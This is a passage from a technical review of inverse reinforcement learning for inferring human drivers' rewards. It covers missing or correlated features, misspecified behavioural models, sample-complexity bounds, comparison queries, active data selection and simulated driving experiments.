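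In a five-cell corridor, the cells have rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right, and the learner observes only whether it is in the middle cell. An expert walks to the right and then alternates between the last two cells. A learner that walks to the left and alternates between the first two cells matches the expert's observable feature total exactly, yet earns the lowest reward of any policy discussed. The middle cell has no weight in the true reward, so ρ is 1. Haug and colleagues point out that the expert could prevent the learner's failure by demonstrating a worse policy that alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right. A driver on a public road isn't trying to teach and won't adjust their driving to help a learner.

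They also prove, under a technical condition on the set of achievable feature totals, that if ρ is above 0, the truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. A driver who does what is best for her will therefore seem to make mistakes, which the fit treats as randomness under the noisily rational model.

In simulated grid worlds with 100 true features, the learner's performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. It was often good even when the risk was fairly high, and Haug and colleagues conclude that their bound is generally too conservative. One reason is that D includes differences in feature totals that cannot occur once the observable totals match. For example, if φ₂ equals φ₁ in every state, deleting φ₂ does no harm because doubling the weight on φ₁ makes up for it. Abbeel and Ng's residual is therefore zero, but the teaching risk is still 0.71.

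Calculating ρ also requires the true weights. A teacher may know them, but an engineer verifying a car doesn't, so they can only calculate what the risk would be under a guess about the missing features.

### Two correlated features, one of them missing

The case in which φ₂ always equals φ₁ is harmless, but features that usually move together are not. Suppose that a driver's reward at each moment is

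r = −φ₁ − φ₂,

where φ₁ is high when another car is close and φ₂ is high when the gap is shrinking quickly. Both are standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1. The designer included only φ₁. For simplicity, suppose that the learner observes the reward values directly and fits the weight by least squares.

In the recordings, the correlation between the features is 0.8. The best weight on φ₁ is the covariance of φ₁ with the reward, −1 − 0.8 = −1.8. The true weight is −1, and the extra −0.8 is the part of φ₂'s effect that φ₁ captures through the correlation. The variance of the reward is 1 + 1 + 2(0.8) = 3.6. The variance of the model's predictions is 1.8² = 3.24, so the model explains 90% of the variance in the reward.

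Now suppose an engineer uses the model in dense traffic moving at a steady speed, where cars are close whether or not the gap is shrinking. The features still have mean 0 and variance 1, but their correlation is 0, so the variance of the reward is 2. The model's error is r + 1.8φ₁ = 0.8φ₁ − φ₂, which has a variance of 0.64 + 1 = 1.64. The model therefore explains 1 − 1.64/2, or 18%, of the reward's variance.

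| Correlation in the new setting | Variance of the reward | Variance of the error | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 | 90% |
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 64% |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.64 | 18% |
| −0.4 | 1.2 | 2.28 | −90% |

When the correlation is below −0.1, the share of variance explained is negative, which means always guessing the average reward would be more accurate than using the model.

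More recordings from the original roads would only make the engineer more certain of a weight of −1.8. The standard error of the weight is about 0.6/√n, so it falls from 0.06 after 100 observations to 0.006 after 10,000. Testing the model on fresh recordings from the same roads would show 90% again. Data from the new setting would correct the weight to −1, but the model would still explain only half of the variance there.

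The error can reverse a prediction. Say the driver can either stay close behind a car at a constant gap (φ₁ = 1, φ₂ = 0) or be further back but closing in fast (φ₁ = 0, φ₂ = 1.5). Her rewards are −1 and −1.5, so she prefers to stay close. The model assigns them −1.8 and 0, so it predicts the opposite. Falsification searches only options whose modeled reward is within 2δ of the best. Her choice is 1.8 below the best, so δ would have to be above 0.9 to cover it.

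*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the same problem in systems trained on human preferences. A reward model that predicts well on its training distribution may lead to bad behaviour once a system optimises against it, because the optimisation changes the distribution. In the lane change, the white car's planner causes this shift by searching for plans to which the model predicts a convenient response. It may find such a plan in a situation where closeness and closing speed are no longer correlated.

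### A wrong account of how reward produces behaviour

A model can have all the right features and still be wrong about how people act on their reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask whether a learner that assumes one behavioural model still gets close to the true reward when people follow another. They consider a large class of behavioural models, including the noisily rational model, each of which turns a reward function into a policy. Their distance measure compares how two reward functions rank policies, regardless of scale, and ranges from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for a reward function and its negative.

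Their most general negative result is that no continuous behavioural model is robust to small changes in the observed policy. For example, if a reward function barely distinguishes between actions, both it and its negative produce nearly random behaviour under the noisily rational model. A slight disturbance in the data can then make one look like the other, even though they rank all policies in opposite orders.

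Small errors in the model's parameters can be just as harmful. If the learner assumes a discount factor γ₁ slightly different from the person's factor γ₂, the distance between the learned and true rewards can be 0.5, which Skalse and Abate describe as nearly orthogonal. This is because adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ doesn't affect behaviour under discount factor γ, for any function Φ of the state. When the two factors differ, the terms don't cancel exactly, and (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) is left over. However small the difference, a large enough Φ makes this remainder outweigh the rest of the reward. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for a learner that is slightly wrong about how actions change the state.

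By contrast, an error in the assumed amount of noise is harmless by this measure, as the earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed. It changes the scale of the learned reward but not the ranking. The error does matter for falsification, because δ is an absolute amount of reward. If an engineer fits a reward at half its true scale and keeps the same δ, the search admits behaviour that can fall twice as far short of the best in true reward.

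The discount result requires a learner that can choose almost any reward function, and a few hand-coded features may be unable to express a suitable Φ. Skalse and Abate mention restricting the set of rewards as a possible remedy, but they warn that the true reward must still be in the set. A short feature list may therefore protect against one kind of misspecification but cause another by excluding the true reward.

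#### When errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion, though they too start with a bad case. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a human policy that is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but still makes the squared error in the inferred reward parameters more than half the largest possible. The construction adds an extremely narrow spike of probability at exactly the recorded actions, but only when the reward parameters have certain values. The spike is too narrow to change the policy much, but it changes which parameters make the recorded actions most probable. A driver, for example, would have to favor one precise steering angle over nearly identical ones, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

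Their positive result rules out such spikes by assuming *strong log-concavity*. This means that the log-probability of an action, as a function of the reward parameters θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount c. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person's policy and the assumed one,

where the average is over the states that the person visits.

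With unlimited data, the argument takes three steps:

1. The fitted parameters make the demonstrations at least as probable under the assumed model as the true parameters do. Because of the curvature, the gain in average log-probability is at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two sets of parameters.
2. No model can give the demonstrations a higher average log-probability than the person's own policy does.
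3. The gain is therefore at most the difference between the person's policy and the assumed model at the true parameters, which is the KL divergence.

For someone with mistaken beliefs about how actions change the state, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by 2|A|R_max/(1 − γ)² times the largest error in those beliefs, where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. The bound is linear in the error, but the multiplier can be large. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, it is 1,000, so an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 10, which is too large to guarantee anything useful.

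Their experiments were more encouraging than these constants. In simulated navigation tasks and a moon-landing game, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the reward. They also trained a policy to imitate ten real players of the game, and the reward error shrank as the assumed model approached that policy. But the only unknown in each task's reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so there was little opportunity for one feature to act as a proxy for another.

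Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which real data rarely provide, and that it's unclear when strong log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because two reward functions with very close parameters can rank all policies in opposite orders.

The right measure depends on what the verifier does with the reward. Falsification with a fixed δ works well for a nearly indifferent driver. If all her options lie within 2δ of the best, the search includes them all, so it doesn't matter if the learned reward has the wrong sign. But the white car's planner relies on the single best response, so there the sign matters and Skalse and Abate's objection applies in full.

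A missing feature can be treated as a special case of Hong and colleagues' problem, in which the driver's policy depends on the known weights and on something the model leaves out. If the missing feature rarely changes what she does, and log-concavity holds, the known weights will be nearly right. The theorem's guarantee covers only those weights, so it doesn't help in the rare situation where the missing feature decides what she does.

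#### Biases and unseen options

Common biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence do not necessarily make people's rewards harder to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared a learner that knew which bias a simulated person had with one that always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption impaired inference much more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead takes a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for her to consider. A learner that assumes she considered both infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more to her.

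A related mistake is to misjudge which options a person chose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts because of their flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper ones will infer that she likes to pay more. Similarly, a driver who speeds up without having seen the white car may seem not to mind a near miss.

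Freedman and colleagues show that such errors are not always harmful. If the person would have made the same choice from either set of options, and each set is equally likely to be the real one or the assumed one, the harm and benefit cancel on average. In the worst case, the best option the person knows about is the worst in the set the robot assumes, and the robot learns the opposite of her true reward.

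#### Recent results that keep the reward class correct

Several theorems from 2025 and 2026 allow for imperfect behaviour but still assume that the learner can express the relevant reward. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) allows the expert's policy to lie outside the learner's set of policies but requires the true reward to lie inside the learner's set of rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert who acts on a reward slightly different from the true one. The learned reward then does about as well in new environments as the expert's effective reward would, apart from the usual estimation error. This result is useful for a driver who slightly overestimates her brakes, provided some setting of the same weights describes how she drives.

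*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies demonstrations from several people, none of whom acts optimally. It proves that two standard methods that fit a single reward to all the demonstrations, maximum-entropy IRL and a method based on pairwise rankings, can keep a fixed error relative to the set of rewards that would explain an optimal demonstrator. This can happen even when the demonstrations are informative enough for the paper's own method, which keeps every reward consistent with all the demonstrators, to have an arbitrarily small error.

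### Adding features

The obvious remedy for a missing feature is to add it. Abbeel and Ng note that any reward function can be represented with a separate feature for each combination of state and action. Haug and colleagues instead give the learner one new feature at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the teaching risk. This worked consistently better than adding features at random, but choosing the feature requires knowing the true weights.

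Sometimes a model has the right features but lacks a combination of them. A driver may mind a small gap more at high speed, which no weighted sum of separate gap and speed features can express. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) includes a test of this type of mismatch, in which the true reward contains products of state variables but the model is limited to their squares. Adding every pairwise product would expand the five driving features to fifteen. A neural network could learn such combinations, but *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* points out that no function of the features, however flexible, can recover information that the features leave out.

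Every added feature also makes estimation harder. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a grid with 64 regions, about a tenth of which had any reward. The algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when they specified in advance which regions had reward. The effect of adding features isn't always severe. In Syed and Schapire's theorem, the number of demonstrations required grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The theorem guarantees good performance, but it doesn't guarantee correct weights.

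Weights are especially hard to estimate accurately when the new feature is strongly correlated with an old one. Including a feature improves predictions on average once its true weight is larger in magnitude than the standard error of its estimate. Suppose the missing feature in the two-feature example has a smaller weight of −0.1, and the observed rewards have noise with variance 1. With a correlation of 0.8, including the feature improves predictions only after about 280 observations, compared with 100 if the features were uncorrelated. An engineer with 150 observations would therefore predict better on average by leaving the feature out, even if she knows that it affects the reward.

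Haug and colleagues' bound contains the same trade-off. Suppose a learner that observes only φ₁ gains a second sensor that measures φ₁ + 0.1φ₂. The two readings determine both features, so the teaching risk falls from 0.71 to 0. But the sensors are so similar that σ falls from 1 to 0.07, which multiplies any mismatch in the observed totals by 14. For a given mismatch τ, the new sensor improves the bound only if τ is less than about 5% of D.

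Extra features can also hide that a needed feature is still missing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* proposes detecting misspecification by estimating both the reward weights and how closely a person's actions follow the reward. If the actions are improbable under every setting of the weights, the second estimate drops, and the robot can stop relying on what it has inferred. According to the paper, this method works less well with a more expressive model, because some setting of the weights will explain almost any single action. The robot would need much more input to detect that no single setting explains all the actions.

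In the example with two equally important features, adding irrelevant features can hide the sign that φ₂ is missing. With only φ₁ in the model, 10% of the variance remains unexplained, and an engineer might wonder why. Suppose she has 30 observations and adds 15 features unrelated to φ₂. By chance alone, they will absorb about half of the unexplained variance, so the model will appear to explain 95% of the variance even though it still omits φ₂.

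## Theory of how much data, and which data, is needed

Suppose the designer has chosen the right features, so some setting of the weights gives the true human reward function. Then only estimation error is left, and the amount of data needed to reduce it depends on what the learner has to achieve. Theorists have studied three targets: performing as well as the person, finding one *compatible* reward (one under which the person's behaviour is optimal), and finding all compatible rewards. Their guarantees can fail with a small probability p, because any finite sample may be unrepresentative.

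### Sample sizes for three targets

Abbeel and Ng look for a policy whose total reward is at most ε below the expert's, judged by the expert's true reward and with future rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. They assume k features with values between 0 and 1, and weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. It is then enough to record m trajectories, where

m ≥ 2k · log(2k/p) / (ε(1 − γ))².

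The proof bounds the gap between the average feature totals in the recorded trajectories and the expert's true averages. A large gap could lead the learner to a worse policy, but becomes less likely with more trajectories. For five features, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and p = 0.05, the formula gives about 530,000 trajectories. The highest possible total reward is 10, so ε = 0.1 is a strict tolerance of 1% of the scale. Allowing 10% would reduce the number to about 5,300.

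Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for a single reward compatible with the expert's policy, which they take as known. They use the samples to estimate how each action changes the state. With n states and k actions (k no longer counts features), they prove that on the order of n² log(nk) samples are enough.

The result requires that there be a reward, scaled so that its absolute values sum to 1, under which the expert's action beats every alternative in every state by at least a margin β. The number of samples needed grows with 1/β², so halving β quadruples the number of samples. If an alternative always ties with the expert's action, no finite sample is enough, because even the slightest estimation error can make the alternative look better. A driver who is almost indifferent between braking and accelerating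 comes close to this case.

For 100 states and five actions, n² log(nk) is only about 62,000, but this leaves out the constants. With γ = 0.9, β = 0.1, p = 0.05 and a 1% chance of reaching each state from the start in one step, the full formula gives about 5.5 × 10¹⁴. The n² log(nk) rate also assumes that the 1% stays fixed as states are added. Because the chances under any one action sum to 1, it has to shrink, so for a fixed number of actions the bound grows at least as fast as n³ log(nk).

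In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2021) prove that no method can reach the same target in general with fewer than order n log n samples. For 100 states, that is about 460 samples, again ignoring constants. The number of samples actually needed could lie anywhere in the wide range between the two results.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the whole set of compatible rewards. The learner has a simulator that it can start in any state. An estimate is accurate to within ε if every reward in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs by at most ε in every state, action and time step, and vice versa. For S states, A actions and H time steps, the hardest problems require a number of samples of order

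H³SA(log(1/p) + S)/ε².

They also prove that sampling every state, action and time step equally often is enough, up to logarithmic factors. With H = 5, S = 100, A = 5, ε = 0.1 and p = 0.05, the expression is about 6 × 10⁸.

| Result | Target | One sample | Leading term | Enough, with constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | perform within 0.1 of the expert | a recorded trajectory | 2 × 10⁵ | 5 × 10⁵ |
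| Komanduru and Honorio | one compatible reward | an observed effect of an action | 6 × 10⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Metelli and colleagues | all compatible rewards, within 0.1 | a call to the simulator | 6 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁰ |

The figure of 6 × 10⁸ is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the proof that so many samples are necessary assumes at least 12 time steps (H ≥ 12) and p ≤ 1/32. With H = 12 and p = 0.03, the published constants give a lower bound of 1.8 million samples and an upper bound of about 8 × 10¹¹. The two bounds grow at nearly the same rate, but the upper bound is more than 400,000 times the lower.

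None of these targets provides the reward error bound δ that falsification uses. Metelli and colleagues' target comes closest, but their ε applies to a single time step. Over five steps, an error of 0.1 per step can add up to 0.5, and reducing the total to 0.1 takes 25 times as many samples. Even then, the driver's reward is only guaranteed to lie near some member of the estimated set. Because that set includes the all-zero reward, an engineer who checked a lane change against every member would have to allow for a driver who might do anything.

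### Why experiments need less data

Abbeel and Ng's experiments needed far fewer demonstrations than their theorem requires. For their grid with 64 regions, the theorem requires about 100,000 trajectories to come within 10 of the expert's total reward, on a scale that goes up to 100, but the learner approached the expert's performance after only a few. In a driving simulator, the algorithm recognisably imitated each of five driving styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, from a single two-minute demonstration of each.

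Two minutes of data were not enough to recover the weights. The careful driver preferred the right lane to the middle lane and the middle lane to the left. The learned weights were 0.0318 for the right lane, 0.0078 for the middle and 0.0077 for the left, so the preference for the middle lane over the left had almost disappeared.

The figure of 530,000 trajectories is so large partly because the proof converts between measures of distance. If the learner matches each feature total separately, the factor k outside the logarithm disappears and about 106,000 trajectories are enough. Most of the remaining 106,000 come from allowing for the most erratic driver possible, whose feature totals jump between the bottom and the top of their range. If each total instead has a standard deviation of a twentieth of its range, a normal approximation gives about 660 trajectories.

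The bounds that count states are large because they treat each state as a separate problem, so observing a driver at one distance from the next car provides no information about her behaviour a metre further back. They also include the samples needed to learn how actions change the state, which an engineer with good equations for the motion of a car already knows. Once the dynamics are known, the remaining task may be small. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that if the expert is perfectly rational, seeing each state once is enough to determine the optimal policy, which takes at most 500 observations with 100 states and five time steps. Real drivers are inconsistent, so an engineer would have to observe each situation repeatedly.

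The noisily rational model also reduces the data needed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that, when the reward is linear in the features, the excess error falls as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees gave only a 1/√n rate. Reducing the excess error tenfold therefore takes ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred times as many. The error in the weights still falls as 1/√n, but the fit worsens with the square of that error, which makes the faster rate possible.

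If the model is correct, standard large-sample theory implies that the average KL divergence between the true and fitted distributions is roughly the number of weights divided by twice the number of demonstrations. For five weights and 12,500 demonstrations, it is about 0.0002, small enough to keep the gap in total reward below the 0.1 used in the earlier example.

Another way to save data is to let the learner plan less far ahead than the person does. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound with one term for limited data and another for the mismatch in planning horizons. If the person's discount factor is 0.9, lowering the learner's from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the coefficient of the data term to a quarter, but adds a mismatch penalty of 5 on a scale where the total reward is at most 10. The bound is too loose to be useful numerically,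 but in experiments on four tasks a shorter horizon often improved imitation when data were scarce. This benefit may not carry over to new roads, because Skalse and Abate showed that a slightly wrong discount factor can leave the learned reward almost unrelated to the true one.

Restricting the possible rewards can also make learning less stable, as in this driving example adapted from Metelli and colleagues. A driver chooses a lane with a 51% chance of being clear over one with a 50% chance. If her reward depends only on where she ends up, her choice implies that she prefers a clear road to a jam. An engineer whose data put the first lane's chance at 49% would conclude that she prefers the jam. A model in which the choice of lane can have its own reward avoids this sudden reversal, but there is more to estimate.

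### What one road leaves undetermined

More data from the same place may not help at all. Suppose a driver is behind a slow lorry and can either stay there or overtake. Her reward for overtaking, compared with staying, is

a × (seconds saved) − b × (closeness to other cars).

On the first road, overtaking saves 10 seconds and has a closeness of 1. After thousands of recordings, an engineer knows that the driver overtakes 73% of the time. Under the noisily rational model, this means that 10a − b = 1, where a is the weight on seconds saved and b is the weight on closeness. Many pairs of weights satisfy that equation, and they make different predictions for a second road, where overtaking is just as close but saves only 5 seconds.

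| a | b | Overtakes on the first road | Overtakes on the second road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 73% | 62% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 73% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 73% | 18% |

Recordings from the second road would determine a and b. If she overtakes 38% of the time there, then 5a − b = −0.5, and the two equations together give a = 0.3 and b = 2. But not every new road helps. If overtaking saves 20 seconds and has a closeness of 2, all three pairs predict that she overtakes 88% of the time, because the new equation is the first with both sides doubled.

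Roads that differ only slightly help only a little. If the second road saved 9 seconds instead of 5, the engineer would have to estimate *a* from a difference of one second rather than five. The same random error in the two overtaking rates would then produce five times the error in *a*, and the engineer would need about 25 times as many recordings to compensate.

The same is true of longer tasks. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that demonstrations in one environment determine the reward only up to changes that don't affect behaviour there, while two sufficiently different environments can be enough to remove the ambiguity. The changes that don't affect behaviour include any change to the reward of a state that nobody can reach. Recordings from a road without a hard shoulder, for example, provide no evidence of how a driver feels about using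 one.

Recording more people on the first road doesn't necessarily help either. A second driver with the same weights and the same options only repeats the first equation. If she has the same weights but a faster car, overtaking saves her a different number of seconds, so her choices provide a new equation. If her weights differ, they also add two unknowns.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, ask what to do when no further data are available. They start with an expert whose policy is known exactly, which is equivalent to having infinitely many demonstrations, and sort existing methods by how they handle the rewards still compatible with that policy. Some methods pick any compatible reward, which often fails in a new environment, while others plan for the worst one, which can be too conservative. They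 prefer to average, and derive a formula for the average reward in a bounded part of the compatible set.

Averaging makes sense for a robot that has to choose one policy, but it can mislead a verifier. The average of the three pairs in the table, a = 0.3 and b = 2, predicts that the driver will usually stay behind the lorry on the second road, but one of the pairs predicts that she will usually overtake. A safety check would have to cover both responses until someone had collected data on the second road.

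### Rare situations and misleading fits

Even when the data could identify the reward, a model can fit them closely and still rank rare behaviour wrongly. If a manoeuvre makes up a share q of the recordings, an error of size e in its reward adds only q × e to the average error. Suppose the orange driver speeds up to close the gap in one recording out of 1,000, and her true reward for doing so is 2 below her reward for yielding. A model that puts it 0.5 above yielding is wrong by 2.5, but this adds only 0.0025 to its average error. The model may fit the other 999 recordings perfectly and still predict that she will close the gap whenever she can.

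To rule out such a reversal, the engineer needs an average error below 0.002, which is the manoeuvre's share of the recordings multiplied by the true difference in reward. If the manoeuvre is ten times rarer, the limit is ten times lower. If the recordings don't include the manoeuvre, the learned reward for it can be wrong even when the average error is zero.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's fast rate needs no assumption about data coverage, but it doesn't solve this problem. Their error measure gives little importance to mistakes in weights that hardly affect behaviour in the recorded situations. For example, an error in the weight on other vehicles doesn't count if every recording comes from an empty road.

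Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate how much more data is needed when coverage is poor. For each combination of state and action, they divide its frequency under the behaviour of interest by its frequency in the data. They add up these ratios and divide the total by the number of states times the number of time steps to get a coefficient, C*. The number of recorded episodes their method needs is proportional to C*.

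In a simple case with a single time step, driving consists of open road and tight gaps. If tight gaps make up 1% of the recordings but half of the situations that matter for the verdict, C* is (0.5/0.99 + 0.5/0.01)/2, or about 25. The engineer then needs about 25 times as many episodes as with recordings split evenly between the two. C* rises to about 250 if tight gaps make up 0.1% of the recordings, and it is infinite if the recordings contain none.

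Zhao and colleagues also prove that planning with a learned reward is nearly as good as planning with the true one when the two are close under a near-optimal policy and the learned reward never exceeds the true one. Their algorithm meets the second condition by subtracting a penalty that is larger where there is less data. The model in the gap-closing example violates this condition because it overvalues a rare manoeuvre. With the penalty, the learner would avoid the manoeuvre until it had more evidence.

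This caution protects a machine that uses the learned reward to plan its own actions. In a model of another driver it could do harm, because the model would predict that the driver avoids every unusual manoeuvre, including dangerous ones. A falsifier needs the opposite adjustment, with a larger error allowance δ(u) for each manoeuvre u that the data cover poorly. The falsifier would then search every u for which R(u) + δ(u) is greater than R(u′) − δ(u′) for every alternative u′. A single δ for all trajectories has to be large enough for the rarest manoeuvre, which makes the search unnecessarily wide for common ones.

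### How much a comparison reveals

Comparison queries can separate weights that demonstrations on one road can't. An engineer could show the driver two trajectories that are equally close to other cars but differ by 5 seconds in arrival time. The answers depend only on a, so with enough of them the engineer could choose among the three pairs of weights without a second road. But comparisons reveal weights only through the features that differ between the two trajectories. If time saved and closeness always increase together in the queries, the ambiguity remains.

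A comparison also generally provides less information per query than a demonstration, as *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes.

A counting argument gives a minimum number of queries. Ten yes/no answers can lead a method to at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different estimates. Only the relative sizes and signs of the weights matter, so five weights define a direction in five-dimensional space. Having an estimate within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of every possible direction requires more than 53,000 estimates. The engineer therefore needs at least 16 answers, even if the person never makes a mistake. The ten answers per participant in Sadigh's study were too few to guarantee this precision for every person.

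If the answers contain no mistakes, well-chosen queries can come fairly close to this minimum. Random queries become less useful as the range of plausible weights shrinks, because the engineer can already predict the answers to most of them.

Learning the weights takes more answers when people answer inconsistently. Under the noisily rational model with weights w and features Φ, a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)))). The information one answer provides about the weights is the probability of choosing A times the probability of choosing B, multiplied by the squared length of the feature difference. The product of the two probabilities is at most ¼, reached when the person is equally likely to choose either trajectory. If feature differences have a length of at most 1, an unbiased estimate of five weights, each with a standard error of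 0.1, takes at least 2,000 answers.

Comparing two trajectories gives more information when they differ more, as long as the person still finds the choice difficult. Good queries can greatly reduce the number of answers needed, but they can't change the square-root rate at which error falls as answers accumulate.

### Choosing which data to collect

A learner can also choose where to request demonstrations. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, gives the example of a person who would rather have a treasure but recommends the path to a carrot because the treasure is very hard to reach. A learner that doesn't explore the paths can't tell whether she prefers carrots. The paper's algorithm explores where its uncertainty about the environment and the expert matters most.

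In the worst case, the active exploration algorithm of Lindner and colleagues needs on the order of H⁵SA/ε² samples for rewards between 0 and 1. Uniform sampling has a bound of the same order but requires a simulator that can start in any state, which active exploration does not need. Lindner and colleagues also prove a better bound for problems in which the alternatives are clearly worse than the best action. In simulations, their algorithm did much better than simpler exploration strategies.

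Lindner and colleagues' target is weaker than a full match between the sets of compatible rewards. Zhao and colleagues construct pairs of problems that are identical by Lindner and colleagues' measure but have compatible rewards that are far apart.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner chooses between environments instead of states. The algorithm first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until it has a reasonable estimate of the weights. It then calculates how much changing each combination of weights would alter the expert's behaviour in each environment, and compares this with the information it already has. The next demonstration comes from the environment where the expert's behaviour depends most on weights that are still uncertain. In the overtaking example, the algorithm would choose the road that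 saves 5 seconds over the road that doubles both the time saved and the closeness.

After the initial phase, the loss from using the learned reward in any of the available environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations, regardless of the number of environments. In experiments, the method learned equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The initial phase required by the theory can be very long, because the information it must collect grows with the fourth power of the number of time steps. A much shorter phase worked in the experiments.

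The proof assumes that the reward is linear in known features, that the learner knows how noisy the expert is, and that the expert will demonstrate the task in whichever environment the learner picks. An engineer can meet the last condition in a driving simulator by changing the road and traffic, if people drive there as they do on real roads. In an environment outside the available set, some error can remain no matter how many demonstrations the expert gives. For example, if none of the simulated roads includes a tight gap, the algorithm can't learn how a driver behaves in one.

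Active selection also relies on the model's uncertainty about the weights to choose queries. An error from a missing feature may not show up as that kind of uncertainty, so the algorithm may not collect the data that would expose it. The selected comparisons are unsuitable for estimating δ with Sadigh and colleagues' method, which assumes independent queries. An engineer who chooses queries to learn the weights quickly therefore needs a separate set of independent queries to measure the remaining error.

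## Controlled experiments with simulated and real people

In a controlled experiment, the experimenter sets the driver's true reward function, which is normally unknown, by programming a simulated driver or telling a participant what to aim for. The experimenter can then measure the error in the learned reward. They can also remove a feature or add data while keeping everything else the same, to see how that changes the error. These studies can't show how often real people care about something outside the feature list, because the experimenters decide how often that happens.

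### A reward model against a neural network

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared several ways for a robot car to learn to drive near a person. The robot can plan with a reward model fitted by IRL, like the white car in the lane change. It can instead use a neural network that predicts the person's actions directly from the recent past, the current state and the robot's plan, without assuming that she maximises anything. It can also learn by trial and error, with no model of her.

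The test takes place on a three-lane road. The robot car starts in the middle lane, and trucks block the middle and right lanes ahead of it. The human driver starts behind the robot, in either the middle or the left lane. The robot gets the highest reward by merging in front of her in the left lane, which works because she slows down to make room. It makes less progress if it waits for her to pass.

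The simulated driver maximises a weighted sum of five features: distance to the other car, distance to the lane edges, forward progress, limits on acceleration and turning, and distance to the edge of the road. The driver plans five steps ahead, given the robot's plan. In the first experiment the reward model used the same features and the same planning method, so it had no approximation error.

Both models first learned from recordings of the driver alone on the road, and the robot using the reward model already earned more reward at that point. The two models made very similar predictions, but only the reward model's predictions changed much with the robot's plan. The reward model included a feature for distance to the other car, so it predicted that the driver would yield if the robot moved over. The network had no examples of her reacting to another car, so the robot using it planned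 to let her pass.

This head start depended partly on luck. Recordings of a lone driver can't determine the weight on distance to other cars, and the fit happened to leave that weight above zero. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model would have done no better than the network if the fit had begun from a different starting point and the later data had contained no interaction.

They then added data, training each model five times at each sample size. Recordings in which the robot car drove past the driver at constant speed improved the reward model but not the network. This may be because a planner leads the robot into situations missing from the training data, where the network's errors can grow with the square of the number of steps predicted. The usual remedy is to let the robot drive with the current network, record what happens, refit the network and repeat. That failed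 too, because the robot never tried to merge, so the new recordings didn't include the driver's response to merging.

The network matched the reward model only when the researchers added recordings of a robot that already used the best merging strategy. Even then it needed roughly ten times as much data as the reward model, and after 2,000 samples the robot still, on average, waited for the driver to pass. Trial-and-error learning took several orders of magnitude more data and never came close to the reward model's performance. The network and the task were the same in all three of the network's trials, so the experiment isolates data coverage as the cause. The network needed recordings of merging, and more recordings of waiting could not replace them.

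#### Drivers who break the assumptions

Swamy and colleagues next changed the simulated driver in eight ways and left the reward model as it was.

| Simulated driver | How she differs from the model | What the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructed view | doesn't react to cars in her blind spots | what she knows |
| Lane prediction | swerves away if the robot car turns slightly towards her lane | how she plans |
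| Myopic | plans one step ahead instead of five | how she plans |
| Non-isotropic distance | tolerates cars beside her better than cars in her lane | the shape of a feature |
| Bounded controls | has half the usual limits on acceleration and turning | the constants in a feature |
| Blind-spot protective | dislikes having a car in her blind spot | a missing feature |
| Panicking | is slower, and stops if a car is less than two lengths behind | a rule of thumb |
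| Aggressive | wants to stay just in front of the robot car | the sign and position of a feature |

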